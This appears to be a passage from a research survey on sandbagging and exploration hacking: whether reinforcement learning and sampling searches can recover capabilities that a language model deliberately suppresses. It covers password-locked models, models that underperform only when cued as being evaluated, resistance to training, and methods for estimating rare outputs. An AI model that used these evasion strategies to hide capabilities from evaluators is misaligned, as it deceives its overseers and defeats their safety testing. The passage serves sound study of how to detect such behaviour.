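The same uncertainty affects the run in which resistance broke down. If each step uses the same number of questions, 500 steps in groups of eight draw as many samples as 1,000 steps in groups of four, but the plots for groups of four stop at 800 steps. Resistance in the smaller groups may therefore have lasted only because those runs ended before drawing as many samples. Comparing group sizes at the same total number of samples would separate the effect of group size from the effect of more sampling.

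If honest attempts were rare, the model would be expected to stop underperforming in one run but not in others, because the wait for the first rewarded attempt varies so much. In that case, the model eventually made an honest attempt that received a higher reward than the rest of its group, and training reinforced it. Alternatively, hundreds of small updates, most of them uninformative, could have gradually weakened the habit of underperforming until honest attempts became common. A count of honest attempts before performance rose would help distinguish these explanations, but the papers do not report one.

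Increasing the group size from four to eight lowers 1/n only from 25% to 12.5%. That change is tiny by comparison with the BroRL experiments on ordinary models, which used groups of 512, and with the probability of a known secret, which could be one in a million or less. The result shows that a simple rule can persist when the group size doubles, but not whether it would persist after a hundredfold increase.

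### Suppression that depends on the context

The models described so far always fail at the task. Jang and colleagues also trained models to fail only when the prompt contains a cue and perform normally otherwise. This is closer to the worry that a model might underperform only when it detects a capability test. Good performance without the cue also shows that the model still has the skill.

On BigCodeBench, the cue was a line that loads a software package widely used for safety evaluations. The locked model passed about 65% of the test cases without the cue, the same as the original model, but only about 20% with it, because it wrote programs that ran but contained logical errors. The researchers compared a weakly locked version, after 40 steps of fine-tuning, with a strongly locked one, after 180 steps.

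Under GRPO, the weakly locked version's score on prompts with the cue rose to two or three times its initial value. The strongly locked version's training curve stayed flat. On held-out problems it improved only about as much, in absolute terms, as it did on prompts without the cue. This pattern did not change with a different learning rate and batch size, a sampling temperature of 0.9 instead of 0.7, or the removal of dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training).

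In a summary of the work, Jang, Falck and colleagues describe a clear threshold effect. The 1/n account would predict a threshold, because as fine-tuning makes honest solutions rarer, a run of fixed length should at some point stop finding enough of them. But two versions are too few to show where that point lies or whether the change is sudden. The researchers also do not report how often either version wrote an honest solution during training.

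Strong locking made the model's programs more varied in wording, both within a single output and between outputs for the same prompt. The model was therefore not resisting by repeating itself, and determinism can't be the general explanation of resistance, even if it helps on multiple-choice questions. A developer who measured only diversity of wording would have concluded that the model was exploring well.

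Jang and colleagues also argue that graded rewards make suppression harder. BigCodeBench has an average of 5.6 test cases per problem, and different wrong programs pass different ones, so rewards within a group can differ even when every program is wrong. The earlier sections on partial rewards give good reason to expect this effect, but the experiments don't establish it, because none of them changed the type of reward while keeping the task and the locked model the same. Taken at face value, the results suggest the opposite, since the trained models resisted reinforcement learning on both coding tasks, while the wrong-answer model on the multiple-choice test did not.

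Braun and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion about KernelBench, that suppression is even easier there because a model is less likely to earn a reward by accident. The two claims concern different features of coding tasks. A model is less likely to succeed by chance on a coding task than on a multiple-choice test, which helps the suppressing model, but coding tasks also offer more partial credit, which helps the developer. Partial credit is only useful to the developer if it rewards progress toward the correct answer. On KernelBench, the extra rewards were 0.05 for a kernel that ran and 0.01 for one that compiled, and a model can earn both with the incorrect kernels it was trained to write.

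### A model that got worse

In a version of WMDP-Bio with a simulated web search, Jang and colleagues trained the model to search for vague, loosely related terms whenever a tag marked the question as part of an evaluation. They then ran 500 steps of GRPO in groups of eight, rewarding correct answers and use of the search tool.

An ordinary Qwen3-14B improved with and without the tag. The locked model also improved without the tag, but with it, the model searched more often and became less accurate, even though accuracy carried more weight in the reward. The same pattern held on text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which was not part of the training.

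They present this as a model that learns only in contexts it treats as harmless. At least part of the effect may have a more ordinary explanation. The model got a reward each time it used the tool, whether or not the search was any good. On tagged questions it usually searched badly, so the training may have reinforced the behaviour that was lowering its accuracy. An experiment without the reward for tool use would show how much this mattered.

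In a later test on tagged questions, the locked model answered 80% correctly, compared with 98% for the ordinary model after reinforcement learning. Right answers were therefore common enough that the 1/n limit was not the obstacle. If each sample had an independent 80% chance of being right, 83% of groups of eight would have been mixed, containing both right and wrong answers. If the model instead always got the same fifth of the questions wrong, no group would have been mixed. We can't tell from accuracy alone which case was closer to the truth, and the same was true of the shortest-answer model.

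The 18-point gap also makes this a different kind of resistance from the others. A model that scores 80% on a test of hazardous knowledge has already revealed most of the knowledge the test measures. Hiding the other 18 points would matter mainly if a decision depended on a threshold between 80% and 98%.

### How far the results reach

All the resisting models were 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and the researchers used one implementation of GRPO throughout. A larger model might follow a strategy more reliably, but it might also have stronger habits of answering well and so slip more often. Jang and colleagues note that other algorithms, other ways of shaping the reward or longer training might have recovered more of the hidden skill.

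The resistance was also trained into the models. Jang and colleagues report that it took careful design and many attempts to produce models that resisted reliably, failed in a non-trivial way and behaved normally elsewhere. On WMDP-Bio, the training that instilled the resistance ran for roughly 2,000 steps in groups of ten, according to plots by Braun and colleagues. The training meant to remove it ran for at most 800 steps in groups of four or eight. The attempt to remove the resistance therefore used less training than instilling it did, whereas in practice a developer could use far more.

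For these reasons, the experiments show that resistance is possible, but not that a model would develop it unprompted. Braun and colleagues did an initial test of whether models would resist unprompted, using a fictional defence task in which ten existing models could discover files saying that they were in training and that high scores would be reinforced. In around 10% of trials, a model reasoned about avoiding reinforcement and submitted a deliberately weaker answer. Like the later audit, this experiment covered single attempts, not behaviour under training.

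The main gap in the evidence on the 1/n account is that none of these studies reports how often the suppressed output appeared among the training samples. The random-token control of Greenblatt and colleagues comes closest to providing this figure, because its hit probability, p, was practically zero by design. For the models that followed a strategy, p has to be guessed from accuracy, which is also affected by lucky answers, partial successes and honest attempts that failed.

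## If one suppressed output is sampled and rewarded, does the suppression end?

How much a larger n helps depends on both the number of hits and what each hit does to the model. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the right answer each time it tries one of the 7,118 training problems that Uesato and colleagues used. If one rewarded hit ended the suppression on every problem, the developer would need about 3 million samples in total for a 95% chance of success. If each hit ended the suppression only on its own problem, the developer would need about 3 million samples per problem, or 21 billion in total, to unlock 95% of the problems.

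If one rewarded sample ends the suppression on every problem, the model can maintain it only by keeping its average probability of producing such a sample well below 1/N. But if each rewarded sample ends the suppression on only one problem, the model can produce thousands of them and still suppress most of its capability.

### The cascade argument

Ryan Greenblatt argued in his March 2025 notes for Redwood Research that a small number of hits might be enough to end the suppression. Suppose a model could use twenty security flaws but suppresses all of them. In one sample it uses one and is rewarded, and training makes it more likely to use that flaw again. If a single disposition suppresses all twenty, the same update weakens that disposition, so the model becomes slightly more likely to use the other nineteen too. Some of those then appear in later samples and are rewarded, which weakens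 the disposition further, in what Greenblatt calls a cascade.

To stop the cascade, the model would have to let training teach it to report some flaws while it kept hiding the rest, and Greenblatt suspects that such a policy would be hard to maintain. He adds that a cascade could reach outputs that no human could write. For example, a model that reviews other models' work might hide only the errors it thinks no human would notice. If it mistakenly hid an error that humans had planted, they could train it to report that error, and it might then also report errors they would have missed.

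Whether one rewarded hit starts a cascade depends on how much each update raises the hit probability on other prompts. Suppose every rewarded hit adds the same amount Δ to the average hit probability across the run's prompts, and M samples remain. One hit then leads directly to about ΔM more, or about e^(ΔM) − 1 counting the hits that those lead to in turn. With 200,000 samples left, a Δ of 10⁻⁶ yields about 0.2 further hits, so the hits usually die out. A Δ of 10⁻⁵ yields about six. With a Δ of 10⁻⁴, the average hit probability passes 1% after about 46,000 samples. A cascade therefore requires each hit to raise the average by clearly more than 1/M, and nobody has measured Δ for a model that suppresses outputs on purpose.

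### Evidence from password-locked models

The best evidence that unlocking a model in one domain also unlocks it in others comes from fine-tuning on good solutions, not from reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on 512 solutions from one domain, such as one category of mathematics problem, and tested them on the others. The models usually recovered as much performance as they did when trained on solutions from every domain, although the results varied by subject on a multiple-choice test. Unlocking spread about as well when each domain had its own password, which is harder to explain if each lock is a separate habit.

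Training on a single correct example can end suppression on the same task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to catch them. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the evaluation task restored full performance in every underperforming model. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals.

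A demonstration also gives a stronger training signal than a single rewarded sample. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best when it repeated the same examples many times, whereas GRPO typically uses a rewarded sample for one batch and averages its effect with those of all the other samples. In his notes, Greenblatt describes reinforcement learning on the password-locked models as reasonably but not extremely sample-efficient, and counts this as some evidence against a rapid cascade.

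Greenblatt and colleagues also ran two experiments that come closer to testing the idea. They fine-tuned locked models on solutions from a model of intermediate ability. These solutions were better than the locked models' usual answers but worse than the answers they could give with the password. If a few such examples weakened the lock, the models' accuracy should briefly rise above the level it reached after long training on them. This overshoot was small and appeared only on mathematics problems with solutions from Llama 7B.

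In the other experiment, they fine-tuned locked models on a few solutions from Pythia-7B and then applied reinforcement learning. They describe this fine-tuning as very helpful if it stops earlier than accuracy on held-out problems would suggest. In later notes, Greenblatt calls the same results inconclusive, though he thinks they point to some benefit. Even a clear benefit would not establish a cascade, because imitating a better model raises the hit probability p, and a higher p speeds up reinforcement learning whether or not one hit leads to others.

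A real case may be harder. Greenblatt and colleagues trained these models to do the tasks well when given the password, which may have made the hidden skill easier to bring out than one that no one had trained. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, removing a lock that had been there since initial training took two to four times as much data as removing one added later by fine-tuning. Greenblatt also doubts that the password-locked models understood that they were underperforming. In his notes, he lists whether cascades happen at all as an open question.

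### Five stages

The cascade argument assumes that a hit earns a reward, that the reward changes the policy, and that the change spreads. Any of these can fail. Brown and colleagues trace the full process in *A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking*, the September 2026 analysis that supplied the earlier list of causes of slips:

1. Opportunity: the training prompts include some that would bring out the behaviour.
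2. Failed execution: the model sometimes departs from the behaviour on those prompts.
3. Reward change: the departure earns a different reward.
4. Policy update: the algorithm turns that difference into a change in the weights.
5. Generalisation: the change makes the behaviour less likely on other prompts too.

The 1/n limit concerns only whether the model departs from the behaviour in some sample, and three more things have to go right after that for the behaviour to end. A failure at any stage lets it survive, even if the cause is an ordinary flaw in the training set-up rather than something the model did.

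### Losing a hit to the scorer

A coarse scorer can fail to reward a partial lapse in suppression. If a model that normally plants two bugs in each program plants only one, the program still scores zero on an all-or-nothing test.

A noisy scorer may reward the right answer along with many wrong ones. Suppose it passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If right answers have a probability of one in a million, a million samples contain about one right answer and 10,000 wrong answers that pass. After rejection sampling, about one example in 10,000 in the training set is right, whereas a perfect scorer would have kept only right answers. In general, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the scorer's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, a ratio of 100 here.

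Scoring noise does less damage when right answers are common. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) define J as a scorer's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In their mathematical model of GRPO, accuracy climbs toward 100%, however slowly, whenever J is positive, and falls toward zero when J is negative. Their experiments on Python programming showed the same boundary. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar tolerance in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 0.890 late in training without noise, 0.870 with 30% noise and 0.355 with 50%.

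Neither result applies easily to a suppressed output. Rad and colleagues' equations track the average change in the policy, so even a one-in-a-million output becomes slightly more likely at every step, whereas a real run may never sample it. Even in their model, an output that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

### Losing a hit in the update

A correct reward can still leave the policy almost unchanged. Suppose all eight samples in a GRPO group break into a machine, seven by an ordinary method and one by using a secret flaw. All eight earn the same reward, so each gets an advantage of zero, including the one that revealed the flaw.

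A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward its starting point, so if the model was already suppressing outputs at the start, the penalty helps preserve the suppression. Under the weighting described earlier, a reward of 1 and a penalty strength β of 0.1 multiply the weight of a hit by about 22,000. If hits start at one in a million, their probability at the optimum is only about 2.2%, no matter how many hits the run samples. Hits would become more common than misses only if β were below about 0.07.

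Many algorithms also use clipping, which limits how far one batch can change the probability of a token. Suppose the limit is 20% per batch, and whether the model uses the flaw depends on one token with a probability of one in a million. Raising that probability to 1% would take about 50 batches that contain the token, and the early ones would be very far apart. Brown and colleagues note that clipping can also help by keeping training stable enough to make several updates from the same batch.

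### A critic that learned slowly

In a companion post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues report two experiments on AI debate in which hits were plentiful. In one, which had a single round, a fixed model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and lied on half of them. A critic, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, had to agree or disagree. The researchers had fine-tuned the critic to accept any claim about health but stay critical on other topics. They used only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly.

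They then trained the critic with judges of different strengths. When the critic accepted a health lie, a judge of strength c penalised it with probability c and rewarded it otherwise. A correct verdict always earned full reward, so Rad and colleagues' J equals c for health lies. Their theory therefore predicts that the critic would eventually learn to catch these lies with every judge in the experiment, from c = 0.1 to c = 1.

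Before this training, the critic caught 8% of health lies, compared with 56% for the original model. With a perfect judge, it was catching about 74% near the end of 6,380 steps and was still improving. A critic trained the same way without the earlier fine-tuning had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The gap was larger with weaker judges.

A critic that catches 8% of lies is far from the 1/n limit. Early in the run, it must have earned many rewards for catching them, and the algorithm could also learn from groups in which every verdict was wrong. If one rewarded catch were enough to end the habit, training with a perfect judge would have ended it quickly. But this habit involved no strategy, so the result shows only that suppression can outlast many rewarded samples, not that a model can deliberately make it last.

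A weak judge can also give the same reward to samples that catch the lie and samples that accept it. Suppose one sample in an ordinary GRPO group of eight catches the lie and the other seven accept it. With c = 0.1, there is a 48% chance that all seven still earn full reward, which leaves the successful sample with no advantage. With c = 0.5, the chance is under 1%. Brown and colleagues caution that lowering c makes the reward noisier and also weakens the penalty, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

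### Debaters that slipped and kept underperforming

In the other experiment, researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to debate a copy of itself, with each side's gain being the other's loss. They first fine-tuned the model to answer every MMLU question wrongly. During reinforcement learning, they prompted the debaters to underperform on health questions by always choosing option A and to answer normally on everything else. The run lasted 256 steps of 128 debates each, or about 33,000 in total, and about 14% of them were on health.

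Accuracy on other subjects recovered toward the original model's level. On health questions it recovered much more slowly, and longer debates slowed it further. The judges noticed and penalised these debaters' clumsy underperformance, and the debaters followed the instruction less often as training went on. The slips were affecting the reward and the policy was changing, even though the slow recovery looked like successful exploration hacking.

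The researchers considered whether the two debaters were colluding, but the debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on others. The remaining explanation was generalisation, which the researchers tested by changing the share of health questions in the training data, with and without the instruction to underperform.

| Health questions in training | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
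|---|---|---|
| 14% | Health recovers much more slowly than other subjects | Both recover quickly |
| 50% | Both recover at the same, slower rate | Both recover quickly |
| None | Health improves very little | Health recovers almost as well as other subjects |

Without the instruction, training on other subjects almost restored the model's performance on health. With it, the model had to learn health largely from health questions, which made up only about 4,600 of its debates. Brown and colleagues call this generalisation splitting, where the model's behaviour on one kind of prompt stops training on other prompts from carrying over. In their explanation, the model begins each health question by reasoning about how to underperform, so the rest of its answer follows from a context that never occurs in its training on other subjects. Asking the debaters to write a haiku before each health answer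 did not have the same effect, so the extra text probably has to be relevant to the answer.

A simpler possible explanation is that the two kinds of question were different tasks. The instruction stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model had to disobey it to answer a health question correctly, and questions on other subjects gave the model no practice at disobeying. The researchers say that generalisation splitting may not turn out to be the best explanation. Under either explanation, the suppression was slow to disappear but not permanent, and a balanced mix of questions closed the gap.

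In other experiments too, training on prompts where a model behaved normally did not reliably correct its behaviour on other prompts. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that behaviour tied to a trigger largely survived safety training on prompts without the trigger. Taylor and colleagues could not restore performance by fine-tuning on tasks where their models were not underperforming. Jang and colleagues built a search-tool model that improved on ordinary questions while getting worse on questions marked as part of an evaluation.

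Together with the password-locked results, these findings suggest that training on one suppressed task can unlock others, but that training on tasks the model already does honestly does little to unlock them. If so, rewarding some slips does less to end the suppression than rewarding others. A model that mistakes a weapons question for ordinary biology may answer it correctly without ever deciding whether to hold back, and training on that answer may reinforce only its normal behaviour on ordinary biology. Training on a correct answer given while the model is trying to underperform is more likely to weaken that attempt. No published experiment compares the two kinds of slip.

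### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

Strictly speaking, a hit is neither necessary nor sufficient to end suppression. Some algorithms learn from groups in which every sample failed, and Brown and colleagues allow that training on seemingly unrelated prompts may indirectly weaken the behaviour. The debaters without the instruction recovered on health questions they had never practised. But these routes are weakest where suppression is most worrying. When a model hides an isolated secret such as the security flaw, penalising failures mostly moves it from one failure to another, and training on other tasks gives it no reason to reveal the flaw. In such cases, reinforcement learning will almost always need at least one hit.

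The critic in the debate experiment shows that one hit is not always enough. We don't know how many hits it takes for any model that underperforms strategically. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' figure of about 35 successes for an even chance of learning comes from tiny models that were not suppressing anything, and the number could be considerably higher if the update spreads slowly or the scorer is weak.

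In a capability test, by contrast, the developer only needs to find out what the model can do. One working attack is enough, even if training never makes another more likely, provided that the scorer detects it and someone saves it. The developer can then fine-tune on the saved attack repeatedly instead of relying on a single update. Taylor and colleagues did something close to this with their one demonstration.

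## How large would n have to be?

When one hit is enough, as in a capability test, the hit formula gives the required n. A 95% chance of drawing an output with probability p takes about 3/p samples, which is 3 million when p is one in a million. If a model that reasons before it answers writes 10,000 tokens per sample, and a million tokens cost $10, the search uses 30 billion tokens and costs $300,000. The $10 price is only an illustration, since prices vary widely between models and a developer running its own model pays for hardware instead.

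| Hit probability p | Tokens for a 95% chance on one prompt | Cost for one prompt | Cost for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 30 million | $300 | $30,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 300 million | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 billion | $30,000 | $3 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 30 billion | $300,000 | $30 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 300 billion | $3 million | $300 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 trillion | $300 million | $30 billion |
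| 10⁻¹² | 30 quadrillion | $300 billion | $30 trillion |

Three million samples is not unusual for a training run, and the longest BroRL run drew 20 million. At p = 10⁻⁹ the developer would need 150 times as many samples as that run drew, and at 10⁻¹² no realistic budget would be enough.

The cost depends as much on the length of each output as on its rarity. If each sample is a ten-token answer to a multiple-choice question, 3 million samples cost $300. If each is an agent's attempt to break into a machine and uses a million tokens, the same number costs $30 million. Scoring adds to this, since testing each attack for one minute would take 50,000 machine-hours. Training may also need more than one hit. If it took 35, the number at which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' tiny models had an even chance of learning, the $300,000 search would cost $3.5 million.

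The developer has to choose a budget without knowing p. Suppose it knows only that p lies between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹², with each factor of ten equally likely. Every tenfold increase in spending then adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of a hit. Raising the budget from $300 to $3,000 helps as much as raising it from $30 million to $300 million, so it makes sense to run cheap searches routinely and look for other methods before paying for expensive ones.

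### What a search without a hit proves

The hit formula also implies that a failed search of N samples rules out only values of p above about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule leads to a wrong conclusion at most 5% of the time, but that doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model is hiding nothing. A developer might think there is a 50% chance that a model knows the secret security flaw and would reveal it once in a billion samples. After three million misses, the rule puts p below one in a million, but a model with p = 10⁻⁹ would produce that many misses in a row 99.7% of the time. The developer's estimate should therefore fall only from 50% to 49.9%.

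The rule also assumes that the scorer detects every hit. If it detects only a share τ of them, the bound weakens to 3/(τN). For example, *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a default GSM8K scorer that looks for the answer in one fixed phrase and so marks many correct solutions wrong.

When the samples are spread over many prompts, the rule bounds only the average p across those prompts. For example, three million misses could come from 1,000 samples on each of 3,000 prompts. One of those prompts could have a hit probability of one in a thousand and still produce no hits 37% of the time.

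Above all, the bound holds only for the distribution the developer sampled from, meaning the same weights, prompts and sampling settings. Rewording a prompt can change p greatly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how likely five safety-trained models were to give harmful answers to 309 harmful requests and to 25 ordinary rewordings of each. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording. For another, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. These comparisons use the worst of 25 rewordings, and a figure like 5 × 10⁻¹² is too small to check by sampling. But shifts of several orders of magnitude were common, so even millions of misses on one wording are weak evidence about another.

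### A model that anticipates the budget

A model that expects a search of N samples has to keep p well below 1/N. Drawing ten times as many samples costs the developer ten times as much and requires the model to make p ten times smaller. How much effort that takes the model depends on what it is hiding.

When a secret is easy to leave out, a model may need no extra effort to leave it out more reliably. The same habit of never mentioning a flaw could make p either 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹². At 10⁻¹², a $300 million search would almost certainly fail, as would a $300 one.

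The developer has the advantage when the model can't reduce its slips below some minimum rate. Ambiguous prompts or good answers that closely resemble bad ones might create such a minimum. If the model slips at least once in 10,000 samples and half of its slips succeed, p is at least 5 × 10⁻⁵ however well the model predicts the budget. A test with 1,000 samples then has a 5% chance of at least one success, and one with 60,000 samples has a 95% chance and costs $6,000.

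Nobody has measured such a floor for a model that resists training. In *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities*, prompted models took a simple action at close to the requested rate, even when that rate was below 1 in 100,000, so any floor for easily recognised actions is probably lower than that. The floor could be much higher for programming or research, where the model has to judge the quality of each answer.

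A developer could look for a floor by counting all honest attempts instead of only successful ones. If honest attempts succeed 1% of the time, they are 100 times as common as successes, so finding one takes a hundredth as many samples. This works only if the developer can tell an honest failure from a deliberate one. For programming tasks, a second model could compare each failed program with the programs the first model usually writes.

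### Estimating a probability that is too small to sample

Developers also care about much smaller probabilities because people use these models so heavily. Across a billion requests, an output with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁸ would appear about 30 times. A test with 3 million samples would miss it 91% of the time.

If the developer has the exact text of the target output, it can calculate the text's probability without sampling, by running the text through the model once. But other wordings of the same output may make up most of p. This method also doesn't work directly for a model that reasons first, because the probability of the answer then depends on which reasoning the model writes. And the developer can't use it to test for a secret it doesn't know. In these cases the developer has to extrapolate from what it can observe.

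One approach is to extend the curve of successes against attempts. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, found that the average pass rate on mathematics problems follows a power law in the number of attempts per problem k:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ ak⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This is surprising at first, because on any single problem the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially, as (1 − p)ᵏ. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the power law to the mix of problems, which includes a long tail with tiny success rates. The model soon solves the easy problems, and the failures that remain come from harder and harder ones. For example, if the share of problems with a hit probability below x is proportional to x^0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the share that remains unsolved.

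*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how large the effect of this mix can be. Llama 3 8B solves MATH benchmark problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. At the measured success rates, it would solve only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Extending such a curve assumes that success rates tail off smoothly toward zero, but deliberate suppression could leave a gap. If a model answered half of the prompts normally and kept the others at p = 10⁻⁹, the share solved would climb to 50% and stay close to that even with ten million attempts per prompt. The fit would probably treat the suppressed prompts as impossible. One version of Iyengar's method, for instance, classes some tasks as unsolvable with any number of samples.

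### Extrapolating from the most revealing prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample of prompts to predict the highest p among many more. They measure p for each of 100 to 1,000 prompts and keep the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that −ln(−ln p) for these values should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they extend that line to larger numbers of prompts.

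They tested this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, p was the probability of one specific dangerous answer, which they could calculate without sampling. The forecasts, for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time.

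The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative, but some of its forecasts are badly wrong.

Whether the method would work under deliberate suppression depends on how the model decides when to hold back. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use, and they leave shifts between the two to later work. A password-locked model breaks this assumption completely, because its ten highest values on prompts without the password give no information about what it would do with the password. The method should do better if the model has to judge whether each prompt is about a dangerous topic, because p would then probably rise gradually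 as prompts moved away from the ones it recognises.

### Using the inside of the model

Other estimators use the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) worked with tiny models of one to four layers that always output their top-ranked token. They estimated how often a random input would make the model output a particular token. This is a probability over inputs, whereas p in the rest of this discussion is a probability over outputs for a fixed prompt. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Measuring them took about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and input type, while each estimator could run the model only 65,536 times.

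Some of their methods search for inputs that trigger the rare token and then correct for having searched. Another method doesn't need to find such an input. It splits the activations from each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This gives the right answer only if the two parts vary independently.

The search methods did best in Wu and Hilton's tests, but Wu and Hilton first adjusted all the estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu used the same models without this correction in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). The search methods then often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the pairing method gave estimates that were too high.

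Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a sequence of less rare ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance given the previous step, which is common enough to sample. Their method was less biased than pairing, but pairing scored better when the evaluation heavily penalised underestimates, which are the worse mistake in a test for hidden capabilities.

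Wu and Hilton suggest that such estimates might eventually detect a model that behaves well only in training, even if nobody can find the input that makes it misbehave. Suppression could interfere with the calculation, though. If the part of the network that detects a forbidden output also lowers its probability, the two parts of the activations are no longer independent, and the pairing method might overestimate p. That could be useful, since a capability test is meant to find what the model would do without suppression, but this is speculation.

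Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of complete answers from ordinary chat models. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more common, draw samples from this altered model, and weight each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the change raised p from 10⁻⁴ to 10%, and each hit were 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Then 500 samples would contain about 50 hits, which would count as 0.05 hits after weighting, and dividing by 500 gives the correct 10⁻⁴. With ordinary sampling, the chance of finding any hit in 500 samples would be about 5%.

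In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach the same accuracy. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests where none of those samples was harmful, so the evidence doesn't cover values of p far below 10⁻⁴. Even near 10⁻⁴ the check is rough, since one harmful output in 10,000 is compatible with any p from about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁴.

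The models in this study had learned to refuse from ordinary safety training, the second of the three explanations for a rare output given at the start. A model that suppresses an output on purpose poses an extra problem, because the altered model may suppress it too. If the added vector brings out ordinary attacks but not the secret flaw, every sample misses the flaw and the estimate for it is zero. A developer would get the same estimate if the model did not know about the flaw.

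Two other papers show why this is hard to get around. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but they keep moving the budget toward unfinished outputs whose activations suggest a coming hit. This method needs a signal of which beginnings are promising, and a model that drops the idea early may not give one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that learning such a signal from ordinary samples is itself a rare-event problem, because they contain only one hit per 1/p samples.

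### When the scorer passes wrong outputs

As in the earlier example of a noisy scorer, false passes can far outnumber rare hits. If the hit probability is 10⁻⁵ and the scorer passes every hit but also 1 in 1,000 misses, a search of 300,000 samples yields about three hits and 300 false passes, so about 1% of the accepted outputs are hits. Drawing more samples doesn't improve this share, because hits and false passes grow in proportion.

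Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of success when the developer submits one accepted output at random. Let a be the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. After N samples, the chance of submitting a right answer is

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the hit formula applied to accepted outputs, and a/s is the share of them that are right. In this example, a is 10⁻⁵ and s is about 0.00101.

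| Samples N | Chance of at least one hit | Expected false passes | Chance of submitting a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.1 | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1 | 0.63% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 10 | 0.99% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 100 | 0.99% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 300 | 0.99% |

With 100 samples, the scorer's errors make almost no difference. Beyond 10,000, nearly all the extra hits are lost among the false passes.

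In a capability test, the developer can have experts recheck the accepted outputs. If each check takes an hour, finding the three hits among 300 false passes takes about 300 hours. At p = 10⁻⁶, the same scorer would leave 3,000 false passes, and expert review might cost more than sampling.

If a second automatic scorer passed 1% of misses and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would reduce 300 false passes to three. But Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A different kind of check is more likely to help. For the security flaw, the developer can run each accepted attack on a test machine, where a false pass should be very rare.

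Choosing the most common answer does not solve the problem either. With Llama 3 8B on the MATH problems, at least one sample was right on 98% of problems, but Iyengar reports that majority voting stayed near 43%. Voting is especially unsuitable for finding suppressed outputs because it discards rare answers.

### How often scorers fail in practice

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often wrong programs pass tests. They drew programs until one passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked it with a much larger set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set and failed the second. When a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for sampling more. Programs that passed only after many attempts came mostly from hard problems, where a passing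 program was more likely to be wrong.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic scorer had accepted. They found that 28% were wrong on problems where two attempts were enough to get one accepted and one rejected solution, 35% where it took three or four attempts, and 49% where it took five to eight. Many of the wrong solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Two language-model judges found only 24% and 13% wrong in the last group, so automatic rechecking would have missed many of the errors.

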